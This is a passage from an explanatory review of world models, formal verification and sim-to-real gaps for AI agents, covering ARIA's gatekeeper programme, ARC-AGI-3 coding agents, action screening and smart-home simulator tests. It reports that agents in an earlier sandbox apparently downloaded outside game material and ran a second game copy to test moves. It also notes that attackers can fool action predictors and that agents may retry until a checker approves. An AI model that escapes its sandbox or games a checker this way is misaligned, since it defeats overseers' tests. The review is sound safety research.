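Better models did well in the three worlds that had a hand-written correct version for comparison: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a triage queue. The accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps without an error, while a language model that predicted each next state directly got none of the 24 right. The programs also correctly answered every question about states far outside the usual range. A neural network trained on 10,000 transitions answered none of them correctly. The world model for program repair was simpler still. It ran hidden tests on each proposed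 fix to a faulty Python function.

Such worlds can also be used to train language models. After training on 60 verified worlds, a model with half a billion parameters scored 29 percentage points higher on diagnostic questions in 20 new worlds. A model with 32 billion parameters gained 3 points, which is within the noise. In a separate experiment on simple list-processing rules, a model scored 40% on new worlds after training with correct answers and 6% after training with corrupted ones. Errors in a world model can therefore let bad actions pass the check and also cause agents trained in it to learn the wrong rules.

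These results call for some caution because several of the researchers work at Quome, the company behind the software, and the three worlds are tiny, with rules that a person can write down. The results don't show how often a language model would leave out something important when modeling a real waterworks.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes a stricter loop. A language model would write the world model in PRISM, a language for systems that involve chance, and a model checker would search it and return counterexamples that the language model would use to revise it. This exhaustive check would replace the test cases that Schwoebel and colleagues use, but the paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange also gives the computation required for exhaustive search as one reason such methods are impractical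 in open-ended settings. His example of a warehouse robot shows a second difficulty. The robot learns a world model in the main corridor, and the model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. A model checker would also find no collision, because it would search only the learned model.

### Is the useful world too complex?

That leaves the objection that the world is too complex to model. The tank can test two of the replies from Dalrymple and colleagues.

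The first reply is that a model can include uncertainty. Suppose the tank's roof leaks and rain adds 0 or 1 unit per step. Nobody knows the odds, so the model allows both. The checker now finds the run 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, in which it rains at every step and nobody draws water. The pump is off throughout, so no pump controller could have prevented it. The model accounts for the rain, but the guarantee no longer holds. To restore it, the engineers have to install a drain or assume something about the weather.

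Uncertainty with known odds weakens a guarantee more gradually. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is only 37%, and somebody still has to justify the 1%. A model that accurately represents uncertainty does avoid false guarantees, as the reply says, but this doesn't settle the objection that a model which covers everything may be too vague to guarantee anything useful. ACAS X is better evidence against that objection, since its model allowed for a wide range of pilot behavior and could still be used to clear useful instructions.

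The second reply is that the most dangerous AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which they could only do if accurate models of the world are possible. But causing harm often takes less knowledge than ruling it out. An agent that wants to empty the tank can leave the pump off and wait, without knowing how much water the users draw, as long as they draw some. To prove that the tank never empties, an engineer has to know the most that users will ever draw. An attacker can also watch what happens and adjust, and needs only one run that works, while a guarantee has to cover every run. An AI system could therefore be dangerous even if nobody can model the world well enough to certify that the system is safe.

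Dalrymple and colleagues make a stronger argument when they compare world models with AI systems. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so it may be easier to write a readable model of the world than to understand the AI. They also point out that a model only needs enough detail for the specification at hand. The ACAS X proof supports this, because it didn't need to model engines or weather. How much this helps depends on the domain. Their examples range from translating programs between languages to diagnosing disease and stabilising the climate. For the last two, they say the AI would need a model of the human body or of the climate, but their examples don't explain how to build one that is good enough.

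### What ARIA chose to work on

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports this approach, and its funding choices give some evidence about which domains look tractable. Its Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed-safe paper. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. The technical work centred on controlling cyber-physical systems, in which software runs physical equipment.

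In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme for paying a team to develop specialised AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, so this work no longer seemed worth funding. ARIA also broadened the programme's toolkit to cover software, hardware and systems of several agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now rely on.

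The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), makes cybersecurity the first focus and moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She cites HACMS, an earlier US programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a manned helicopter. Writing the proofs needed to verify software has scaled poorly to larger systems, but she expects AI to change that. Later targets include energy, transport and medical devices, and the thesis also lists water and wastewater operations as a possible application.

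ARIA gives reasons for this other than the complexity of the physical world. Dalrymple says that progress in AI left less time to have an effect and that feedback comes much faster in information technology, and Ammann stresses the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Still, the order of the work fits the objection quite well. Software comes first, where a programming language can define exactly what each instruction does. Physical systems follow as the tools mature. For climate models and epidemiology, the thesis doesn't aim for certified autonomy, and suggests that verifiers may have to check that a model is consistent rather than correct.

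Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will still have to understand and audit.

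## Testing an agent's predictions inside a sandbox

An agent usually has its own expectations about what its actions will do, and these can differ from the consequence model a separate verifier uses. Suppose the agent controlling the tank expects the pump to add 3 units, while the verifier's model correctly predicts 2. The agent will propose some bad plans, and the verifier will block them. If the mistake is in the verifier's model instead, the verifier may approve a plan that floods the tank.

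Testing the agent's predictions shows how often the agent will need correcting, and testing the verifier's model shows whether those corrections are reliable. If the agent also writes the verifier's model, one mistake can affect both the predictions and the model.

A closed sandbox helps with both kinds of test because a tester can find the true outcome of any action, including those the agent didn't take. The tester can save the state, try one action, then go back and try another. Operators who switch on a real pump can't learn what would have happened if they had left it off.

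The 11 tank levels, 2 actions and 3 possible draws make 66 cases, so the tester can ask for a prediction in each and count the errors. Suppose an agent adds what the pump supplies and subtracts what the users draw, but ignores the tank's upper and lower limits. It gets 60 cases right and 6 wrong. For example, it predicts a level of 12 when the pump runs on a full tank and nobody draws water. All six errors are at levels 0, 1, 9 and 10. The original controller keeps the level between 3 and 6, so a tester who checked predictions only while that controller was running would find none of them.

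The tester also has to penalise vague predictions. An agent that doesn't know the next draw should predict a set of levels, such as 4, 5 or 6. But an agent that always predicts "0 to 10" is never wrong, so the tester should count how many levels each prediction includes as well as how often the predictions are wrong.

### Predict, execute, compare, revise

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. The agent records what it expects an action to do.
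2. The sandbox executes the action.
3. A program compares the outcome with the prediction.
4. If they differ, the agent revises its model and checks the new version against all earlier records.

Suppose the agent thinks the pump adds 1 unit. At level 4, with the pump on and a draw of 1, it predicts 4, but the sandbox returns 5. The agent could conclude that the pump always adds 2 units, or that it adds 2 units at level 4 and 1 unit at every other level. Both explanations fit this result equally well. Earlier records may rule out the second. If they don't, the agent needs another test or a preference for simpler rules.

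### Coding agents that write down the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions the player takes compared with first-time human players.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent write its current theory of each game as a Python program. A checking tool replayed the agent's past actions through the program, which had to reproduce the recorded observations exactly. The agent could then plan inside the program. A second tool carried out the plan one action at a time and stopped as soon as the real game differed from the prediction.

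With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% on average. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. Results for individual games varied a lot, and on one, GPT-5.4 scored 100% while GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%. Rodionov suggests that an agent may commit to a wrong model too early and keep refining it instead of considering alternatives.

In earlier versions of the sandbox, one agent appears to have downloaded outside material about its game, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there. An agent with a second copy can see what a move does without predicting it, so its success is weak evidence that it predicts well. Rodionov closed these routes and left the affected results out of the scores.

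In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared four agents to test which parts of the design mattered. The simplest only had to describe the game's rules in words. The second also had to maintain a program. The third was also regularly prompted to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to reproduce every cell of the recorded 64-by-64 grids exactly. The table gives their average scores on the same 25 games.

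| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | With a program | With simplification | With exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Exact replay always came first, though sometimes by a small margin, and it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (weighted by price) as words alone. Its advantage may not come from the replay itself, because the agent using it also received ready-made templates and tools. Requiring a program without replay made GPT-5.5 perform worse. A better language model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than any of these requirements.

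Each agent played each game only once, so small differences in score mean little. In one game, in the strongest setting, the replay agent scored 4.76 and the words-only agent scored 90.56.

In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay agent scored about 99 at both effort settings and completed all 183 game levels. The words-only agent scored 92.34 at the lower setting and 95.97 at the maximum, where it also completed every level and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. However, the games were public before this model came out, so it may have seen material about them in training.

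An agent can therefore do very well without leaving behind a program that anyone could test, though the words-only agent could still write temporary scripts. For safety, the best reason to require a program is that people can run it on cases the agent never met, regardless of how it affects the score. They also need to know that the agent uses it. Rodionov's agents could act in the game without going through their programs, so a program could pass every replay and still have little influence on the agent's choices.

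### Screening actions with predicted text

Many agents work with web pages, terminals and other software that can be described in text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text world models, which take a state and a proposed action and return a description of the next state, such as the page that would appear after a click. Developers can use these models to accept or reject a single action, rank several, or send them all back for rewriting if none looks good enough.

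The survey's example of the simplest screen comes from *From Word to World* (2025), by Li, Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey. The team trained small language models on records of agents acting in five text environments. The best models predicted the next state exactly in over 99% of cases in a household game, 79% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 49% in a collection of software tools.

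In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, and it can't undo the purchase. Before each purchase, the world model predicted whether the purchase would succeed. If it predicted failure, the agent kept shopping. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. With up to 50 checks, the rates rose to only 25.6% and 51.5%.

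Li and colleagues attribute this decline to repeated checking, which changes the agent's context and therefore its behaviour. The decline may also occur because an agent that keeps trying until the predictor approves will eventually find one of the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approves 10% of bad purchases, and its mistakes are independent, an agent proposing only bad purchases has a 19% chance of getting one approved within two tries and a more than 99% chance within 50.

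The survey credits this screen with "preventing catastrophic actions", but the experiment only measured whether agents bought the right things in a simulated shop.

The same experiments produced false clearances, cases that pass in the simulator and fail in the real system. In a text adventure, all of GPT-4o-mini's runs succeeded inside one of the world models, but only 69% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same actions in the actual game.

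In WebShop, the hardest part was predicting search results, which depend on a product list the model can't see. When the researchers started GPT-4o's runs with real search results, its success rate on replay rose from 56% to almost 100% of its normal rate.

The predictors also did worse with agents that behaved differently from those in the training data. In a science game, when the predictor was trained only on GPT-4o's records, GPT-4o-mini's replayed plans succeeded at 49% of that agent's normal rate. Training the predictor on the same amount of data from four different agents raised this to 81%. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four, the same change lowered the figure from 87% to 75%.

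As Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues found in *False Prophets* (2026), attackers can also mislead such predictors into treating harmful actions as safe.

### Looking for evidence against an action

An action can pass every check for supporting evidence and still be wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the invitation's guest list, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled.

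*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that agents should look for evidence that an action is wrong. Its procedure, BlackSwan, interrupts every action that would change something. The agent first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, such as a guest who didn't come. It tests each suspicion by reading existing data, such as the guests' messages, without changing anything. If the evidence confirms a suspicion, the agent drops the action and drafts another.

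Unlike a text world model, this check relies on observations of the environment, but those observations can't show the effects of an action before it happens. BlackSwan lets an action go ahead if executing it is the only way to settle the remaining suspicions. That may be fine for a dinner bill, but a waterworks would need to block such actions or have a simulator that can show their effects first.

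Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan mainly in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. On the harder tasks, an agent without checks succeeded 58.4% of the time, compared with 69.8% for an agent using the best competing method and 84.7% for one using BlackSwan. Adding BlackSwan also raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8% in WebShop and from 98.8% to 99.5% in a household game.

The benefit depended on writing the suspicions down before testing them. In a separate comparison, the full procedure scored 81.6%, while agents that wrote down what had to be true for the action to be right scored 76.0%. Agents that formed their questions while testing scored about 73%, whichever kind of evidence they looked for. An agent that has already seen the evidence may raise only the concerns it can easily answer. For the same reason, an agent should record its predictions before an action takes place.

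The most common remaining error was omission, with 16.1 required changes missing per 100 tasks. Screening handles omissions poorly because there may be no proposed action to check. The guard on the tank had the same weakness. BlackSwan can catch an omission when the agent proposes to finish the task, but it rejected this last action in only 20.7% of failed tasks. It also can't determine what an ambiguous instruction means. On three of the four language models tested, it cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as running the agent without checks.

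### What a capable agent must know

Some agents never state their predictions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must still contain a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's choices.

The theorem concerns goals made of up to $n$ steps that the agent has to complete in order, and also choices between such goals. For every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible policy. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the probability recovered from the agent, then

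$$|\hat P-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The extraction works by offering the agent a choice of goals, so the agent never has to answer questions about the tank. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often the level goes from 4 to 6 when the pump is on. The agent can aim for this to happen either at most $k$ times in 100 tries or more than $k$ times, and its first action shows which goal it chose. If a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first at around $k=33$ as $k$ increases, the probability is about one third.

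The proof requires a finite number of states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and an agent that sees the whole state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes permanent damage, such as a burnt-out pump that nobody can repair. Predicting such damage is one of the most important parts of a safety check. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state.

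The bound is also weak for rare events. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, it puts the estimate of a 50% probability within about 7.5 percentage points. For a 1% probability, it allows an error of about 1.5 points, so the recovered model could assign the event a probability of zero. An agent could therefore be very capable in the theorem's sense and still fail to account for a pipe burst that happens in one step out of a hundred.

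A second theorem shows why the agent has to be general. If it only pursues goals it must reach in the next step, we can't infer anything definite about the transition probabilities from its choices, even if they are perfect. The tank's original controller is simple in a different way, because it has only one goal and its rule doesn't include how much water the pump adds.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the recovered model to plan.

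An earlier result by Richens and Everitt is more relevant to an agent that will leave its sandbox. Richens and colleagues summarise it as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to these changes requires more knowledge than handling new goals in the same environment, because the transition probabilities can be the same whichever of two variables causes the other. An agent can therefore master every goal in the sandbox without knowing what will happen when the environment changes.

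### Two tanks that agree between 3 and 6

Suppose one model of the tank caps the level at 10 and leaves out any extra water. Another also caps the level at 10, but records the extra water as a spill on the floor. The two models make the same predictions for every run that stays between 3 and 6, so even a million such runs would fit both perfectly and give no reason to prefer either.

The two models differ in only three of the 66 cases, all with the pump on: at level 9 with no draw, and at level 10 with a draw of 0 or 1. A tester who picked 20 different cases at random would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all three. Even a tester who tried all 66 would find no difference by reading only the level, because both models give a level of 10 in those three cases. To find the difference, the tester has to start the tank at 9 or 10, run the pump and measure the water on the floor.

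The same limit applies to Rodionov's exact replay. As Rodionov notes, a match with the recorded history doesn't show that a program is right about situations the agent hasn't seen. As with the working pump and the dead one, the tester needs cases where the remaining explanations disagree. The tester can find such cases by having several agents build models independently, comparing the models' predictions and testing wherever they differ. Rodionov suggests keeping several competing models for a similar reason. But comparing the models won't reveal the floor if they all leave it out.

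In a small closed world, a tester can avoid this problem by checking every case, but this only shows whether the agent's predictions match the sandbox. If the sandbox uses the capped model, the tester will mark down an agent that correctly predicts a spill in the real tank and give a perfect score to one that predicts no spill. To find out which agent is right about the real tank, someone has to fill it and check whether it spills.

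## How far simulated results differ from real ones

Filling the real tank to see whether it spills compares one simulated result with one real one. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between what happens in the simulator and in the real system under the same behaviour. Researchers measure it in at least three ways, which can give conflicting results for the same simulator.

### Next states, scores and verdicts

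The most detailed measure compares single steps. An engineer puts the simulator and the real tank in the same state, takes the same action in both, and subtracts one resulting level from the other. If the pump has worn down and adds 1 unit instead of 2, the gap is 1 unit whenever the pump runs. This measure matters most for proofs, because the proof about the tank relied on all twelve transitions being right.

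A second measure compares scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap for a policy $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same score in simulation and in reality. This is useful for choosing between agents or estimating how well one will do on average.

The third measures whether a case that passes in the simulator also passes in reality. It matters most when someone has to decide whether to release a particular plan or action.

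A pump that adds 3 units instead of 2 has the same next-state gap as the worn one, but it keeps the tank between 3 and 7, so the verdict doesn't change, whereas the worn pump can let the tank run dry. An agent can also get the same score in simulation and reality when every simulated verdict is wrong. Suppose a simulator gets all ten cases wrong, with five that pass in simulation but fail in reality and five that fail in simulation but pass in reality. The agent scores 50% in both, so $G(\pi)$ is zero.

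### Where the gap comes from

Each of the following differences can make the tank unsafe, although the controller passed in the model.

| Cause | In the real tank | A run that ends badly |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | Rain adds 1 unit per step | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Wrong parameter | The pump adds 1 unit instead of 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Timing | The level readings arrive two steps late | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
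| Sensing | The sensor reads 3 units too high | 4, 2, 0 |
| Other actors' reactions | Users notice the low level, start storing water and draw 3 units | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

Small errors of the same kinds may do no harm. With readings only one step late, the level can fall to 1 or rise to 8, but the tank never empties or overflows. A bad run doesn't always reveal its cause, since the worn pump and the extra demand produce the same levels in the table.

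Liu and colleagues sort the causes into four groups: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and the reward, which is how the result is scored. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) organises remedies under the same four headings. The tank table doesn't cover differences in reward, which can arise when a simulator leaves out the cost or delay of an action that succeeds.

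Testers can separate the causes of the difference by replacing simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tested one simulation-trained agent in simulation, in a system with real-world inputs, and in the full real system, and found that the agent transferred poorly once real-world factors were added.

### Smart lights that passed in the simulator

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured the gap in verdicts for agents that control a home. For a scenario $x$ and a property $\phi$, let $V_Q$ be the verdict of the simulator or other test system and $V_T$ the verdict in the real home. They define *verdict fidelity* and *false clearance risk* as

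$$\mathrm{VF}_\phi = \Pr[V_Q^\phi(x) = V_T^\phi(x)], \qquad \mathrm{FCR}_\phi = \Pr[V_T^\phi(x) = \text{fail} \mid V_Q^\phi(x) = \text{pass}].$$

Verdict fidelity is the share of all plans on which the simulator and reality agree. False clearance risk is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality, which matters to anyone who releases every plan that passes. Suppose a simulator correctly rejects 90 bad plans and passes 10 others, 5 of which fail in reality. Its verdict fidelity is 95%, but its false clearance risk is 50%.

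In the main test, Zhan and colleagues compared the simulator SimuHome with real smart lights. They checked four properties, some of them at set delays as short as 0.05 seconds after the command. The simulator passed all 240 trials.

| Property | What has to be true | Real failures in 240 trials | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The change is in place when the command returns | 240 | 100% |
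| Reported state | The home's software shows the new state at the chosen delay | 20 | 8.3% |
| Observable effect | A camera shows the light in its new state at the chosen delay | 42 | 17.5% |
| Settled state | The light ends up in the right state | 0 | 0% |

Every light ended up in the right state, so these were all timing failures. With delays of up to a quarter of a second, the observable failures occurred only when a light was supposed to turn off. Zhan and colleagues explain the completion failures using a later test, in which a live agent read the light's state before the software had updated it.

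The 17.5% depends on the delays that the researchers chose, so it is not a general failure rate for smart lights. A tester who waited for the lights to settle would have found no failures. Whether a quarter of a second matters depends on what the agent does next. Some delays were much longer. When somebody switched on a television by other means, the software kept showing the old state for at least about 160 seconds in the two cases that the researchers could time clearly.

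The real measurements needed checking too. Before each session, the camera had to show a clear difference in brightness between "on" and "off". Dusk invalidated one early session and midday sun another. If the evidence for a verdict was missing or unreliable, the researchers recorded an abstention and left the case out of both probabilities, but still reported the number of abstentions.

Since the failures followed a pattern, Zhan and colleagues tried to predict them. They grouped earlier simulated passes by property, device path, and details such as whether a light was going on or off. If $k$ of the $n$ passes in a group had failed in reality, they estimated the risk as $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, which is never zero. They then fixed these estimates and tested them on a path where they had taken no physical measurements, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The simulated passes in this test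 came from the home's own software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

The researchers ran two rounds of tests, with 36 trials in three sessions and then 96 trials in eight. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), so lower is better. Their estimates scored 0.111 in the first round and 0.088 in the second. A baseline that ignored the property scored 0.162 and 0.200, and did worse than the researchers' estimates in all eleven sessions. Estimates that treated every pass as 99% reliable scored 0.191 and 0.317.

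However, a simple table of each device's past delays scored 0.164 in the first round and 0.034 in the second, where it beat the new estimates in seven of eight sessions. The researchers controlled the light with curtains in that round, and they suggest that stored delays work best when conditions stay the same. Six of the eight sessions had identical results in all twelve trials, so they provide less independent evidence than the number of sessions suggests.

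Zhan and colleagues also ran a second smart-home simulator, S5-HES, on scenarios with 160 stored physical results. S5-HES agreed with SimuHome whenever both gave a result, including on the cases that had failed in reality. Requiring both to pass lowered the false clearance risk for observable effects from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because S5-HES works in steps of 0.1 seconds and couldn't give a result for the 40 cases with a delay of 0.05 seconds.

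The evidence for prediction comes from 132 trials in one home, all on one type of path. At two other sites, 120 and 80 trials produced no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled state. The software there shows a new state only after the device confirms it, so it can't report a change too early. The cameras at both sites were too imprecise to judge changes within a second, so those cases ended in abstentions.

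The 240 trials produced no failures in the settled state, but even if they were independent, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2% at 95% confidence. Repeated trials in one home aren't independent, so the upper limit could be higher. The researchers tested only lights and a few isolated stand-ins for other devices, because a false clearance could be dangerous with a real heater.

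The comparison also requires an agent to do what the scenario calls for. One planning agent did so in all 32 physical trials, and the camera detected 12 observable failures. In simulation, two other set-ups followed the scenarios in only 52% to 88% of runs. Switching one of them to a different model and service raised its share to 100%, but the researchers changed several parts at once, so they can't say which made the difference.

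### Earlier tests with cars and robots

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulated and track results for a self-driving car that turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates. They built a digital twin of a Californian test track and simulated 1,294 versions of the crossing. They counted a version as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, and about 2% were unsafe. They then ran seven versions on the track with a dummy, 23 times in total.

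The simulator predicted that 8 runs would be unsafe, and 5 were, including one in which the car hit the dummy. It predicted that the other 15 would be safe, and 14 were. In Zhan and colleagues' terms, the verdict fidelity was about 83% and the false clearance risk about 7%. But with so few runs, the true risk could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%, and the researchers had deliberately included versions close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. In the one false clearance, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres away, while the real car came within 1.94 metres.

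A single real run can also be unrepresentative. In five track runs of the same version, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Fremont and colleagues reran the simulation with settings recorded on the track and measured the worst mismatch between the real and simulated paths, counting a metre of distance and a second of delay equally. The mismatch was 5 to 11, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to find dangerous cases but not to guarantee anything about the real car, which would require a bound on this mismatch.

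Track tests are slow (eight people needed half a day just to set up this one), so it would help if simulation could at least show which of several agents is best. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested this with nine navigation agents in a real room and a scanned copy of it, for a total of 810 runs. They calculated the correlation between the simulated and real scores, where 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones and 0 means no linear relationship.

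The correlation between simulated and real success rates at reaching the goal was only 0.18. Almost every agent succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, but 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the opposite order in the real room. One reason for the differences was that simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, which trained agents used to take shortcuts, while the real robot stopped on contact.

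After Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, the correlations rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score. But they chose this set-up from 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise using the same agents and room, so the higher correlations are probably too optimistic. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) later reported a correlation of −0.475 between results on a general simulated benchmark and on real robots, compared with 0.895 for simulations that mirrored the real set-up. That comparison covered only four tasks.

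An agent that passes in simulation may still fail in reality, even if simulated and real success rates correlate perfectly. A simulator that overstates every agent's success rate by 30 percentage points still ranks the agents correctly. It can therefore help somebody choose the best pump controller, but it doesn't show whether that controller is safe.

### Software agents

Software agents also meet conditions that their tests left out. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who writes in Chinese to an agent whose tools expect English. The agent may understand the request and pick the right tool, but then give it a value in Chinese that it can't use. In the results they cite, GPT-5's error rate was 13.5% in English and 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's was 5.5% in English and 46.5% in Chinese.

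Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of problems in *AgentRobustBench*, first titled *When Simulation Lies*. They took 199 short tasks in which a language model has to call a tool correctly, and altered them in 22 ways based on reported bugs or earlier studies. Across 21 models, typos and rephrased text lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Extra tools with confusing names or descriptions usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, an error message after the first call by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed by about 40.

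Typos have a small effect and a change of language has a large one, though both alter what the agent observes. A category such as "observation" is therefore too broad to predict the size of the gap between simulated and real results.

Larger models weren't reliably more robust. In one family, the drop after an error message was about 30 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 40 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Training on altered tasks reduced the same drop from 31.5 to 23.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, even though the training included no error messages.

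Zhou and colleagues inserted the problems themselves, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail in use. In the error tests, the first call failed every time. If a real service failed on 1% of calls, a drop of 30 points after each failure would lower average accuracy by only about 0.3 points. The benchmark also gives full credit for retrying the right tool after a timeout. With a real payment service, retrying could make the agent pay twice, because a timeout doesn't show whether the first payment went through.

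Simulations can also misrepresent how people react to an agent's actions. Testers often have a language model play the user, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) treats the difference between simulated and human users as its own sim-to-real gap.

### A ladder of evidence for learned simulators

The gap between simulated and real results is especially hard to measure when the simulator is a neural network that generates video. A driving simulator of this kind learns from recordings of what drivers did, so it may be unreliable for actions they rarely took. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for such simulators, each of which also requires the levels below it.

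| Level | What developers have to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic and stays coherent |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes |
| L2 | The simulator responds correctly within a stated range of conditions and length of time, and refuses cases outside them |
| L3 | Testers can detect failures at the edge of that range and tell whether the simulator or the agent caused them |
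| L4 | Within the range, simulated results correlate with measured real ones |

Only at L4 does a simulated pass count as evidence that an agent is safe.

Oefinger and colleagues used the lower levels to test two models that generate driving videos, Vista and Epona. Vista scored slightly better on the standard measure of realism, with 151.3 against 159.4 (lower is better). But the car performed the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of Vista's clips, compared with 54% of Epona's and 12.5% by chance. Vista's average path error stayed within half a lane for 1.6 seconds and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. This shows that realistic video doesn't guarantee correct responses to actions, but two models are too few to show how often a model produces realistic video and still responds incorrectly.

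The upper levels are still mostly a plan. Oefinger and colleagues say that general methods for L2 don't exist yet, that L3 needs scarce data on real failures, and that nobody has tested whether the levels are in the right order. L4 also seems too weak a basis for releasing actions, because a simulator's results can correlate highly with real results while the simulator still passes unsafe agents. Zhan and colleagues describe their verdict measures as a version of L4. These measures are stricter because they count simulated passes that fail in reality, but the team has so far tested them only on ordinary simulators.

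### Can a simpler simulator be better?

Making a simulation more detailed doesn't always bring its results closer to real ones. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) compared two simulations for training four-legged robots to find their way through buildings. The detailed one modelled leg movements and contact with the ground, while the simple one moved the robot's body straight to its next position. The researchers then tested the trained agents on a real Spot robot.

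Agents trained in the simple simulation reached the goal in all 15 real runs, while those trained in two detailed simulators succeeded in 40% and about 67% of their real runs. The simple simulation ran much faster, so its agents gained about ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The agents trained in the detailed simulators also seem to have learned quirks of the simulated physics. For one type of robot, agents trained in one detailed simulator succeeded 49.8% of the time there, but only 22.3% of the time in another.

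This supports simple sandboxes only under certain conditions. The training simulation could leave out the legs because the real robot came with a manufacturer's controller that reliably turned commands such as "move forward" into leg movements. Truong and colleagues say detailed simulation is still essential for tasks such as handling objects with fingers or learning to walk.

Their result is also about training rather than checking. An agent can learn good routes in a simulation where robots never fall over, but a safety check in that simulation could never detect a fall. Less detail can also make a simulator worse at predicting real results. When Kadian and colleagues removed 5% of the triangles in their scanned room, the correlation between simulated and real results fell by 23%.

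A simple model of a water tank can treat "pump on" as adding 2 units of water and leave out the motor, as long as the real pump reliably delivers 2 units. Leaving out the motor also keeps the model small enough to check exhaustively. The model must include rain, though, because nothing in the real tank removes the water it adds.

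## Agents that exploit errors in the simulator

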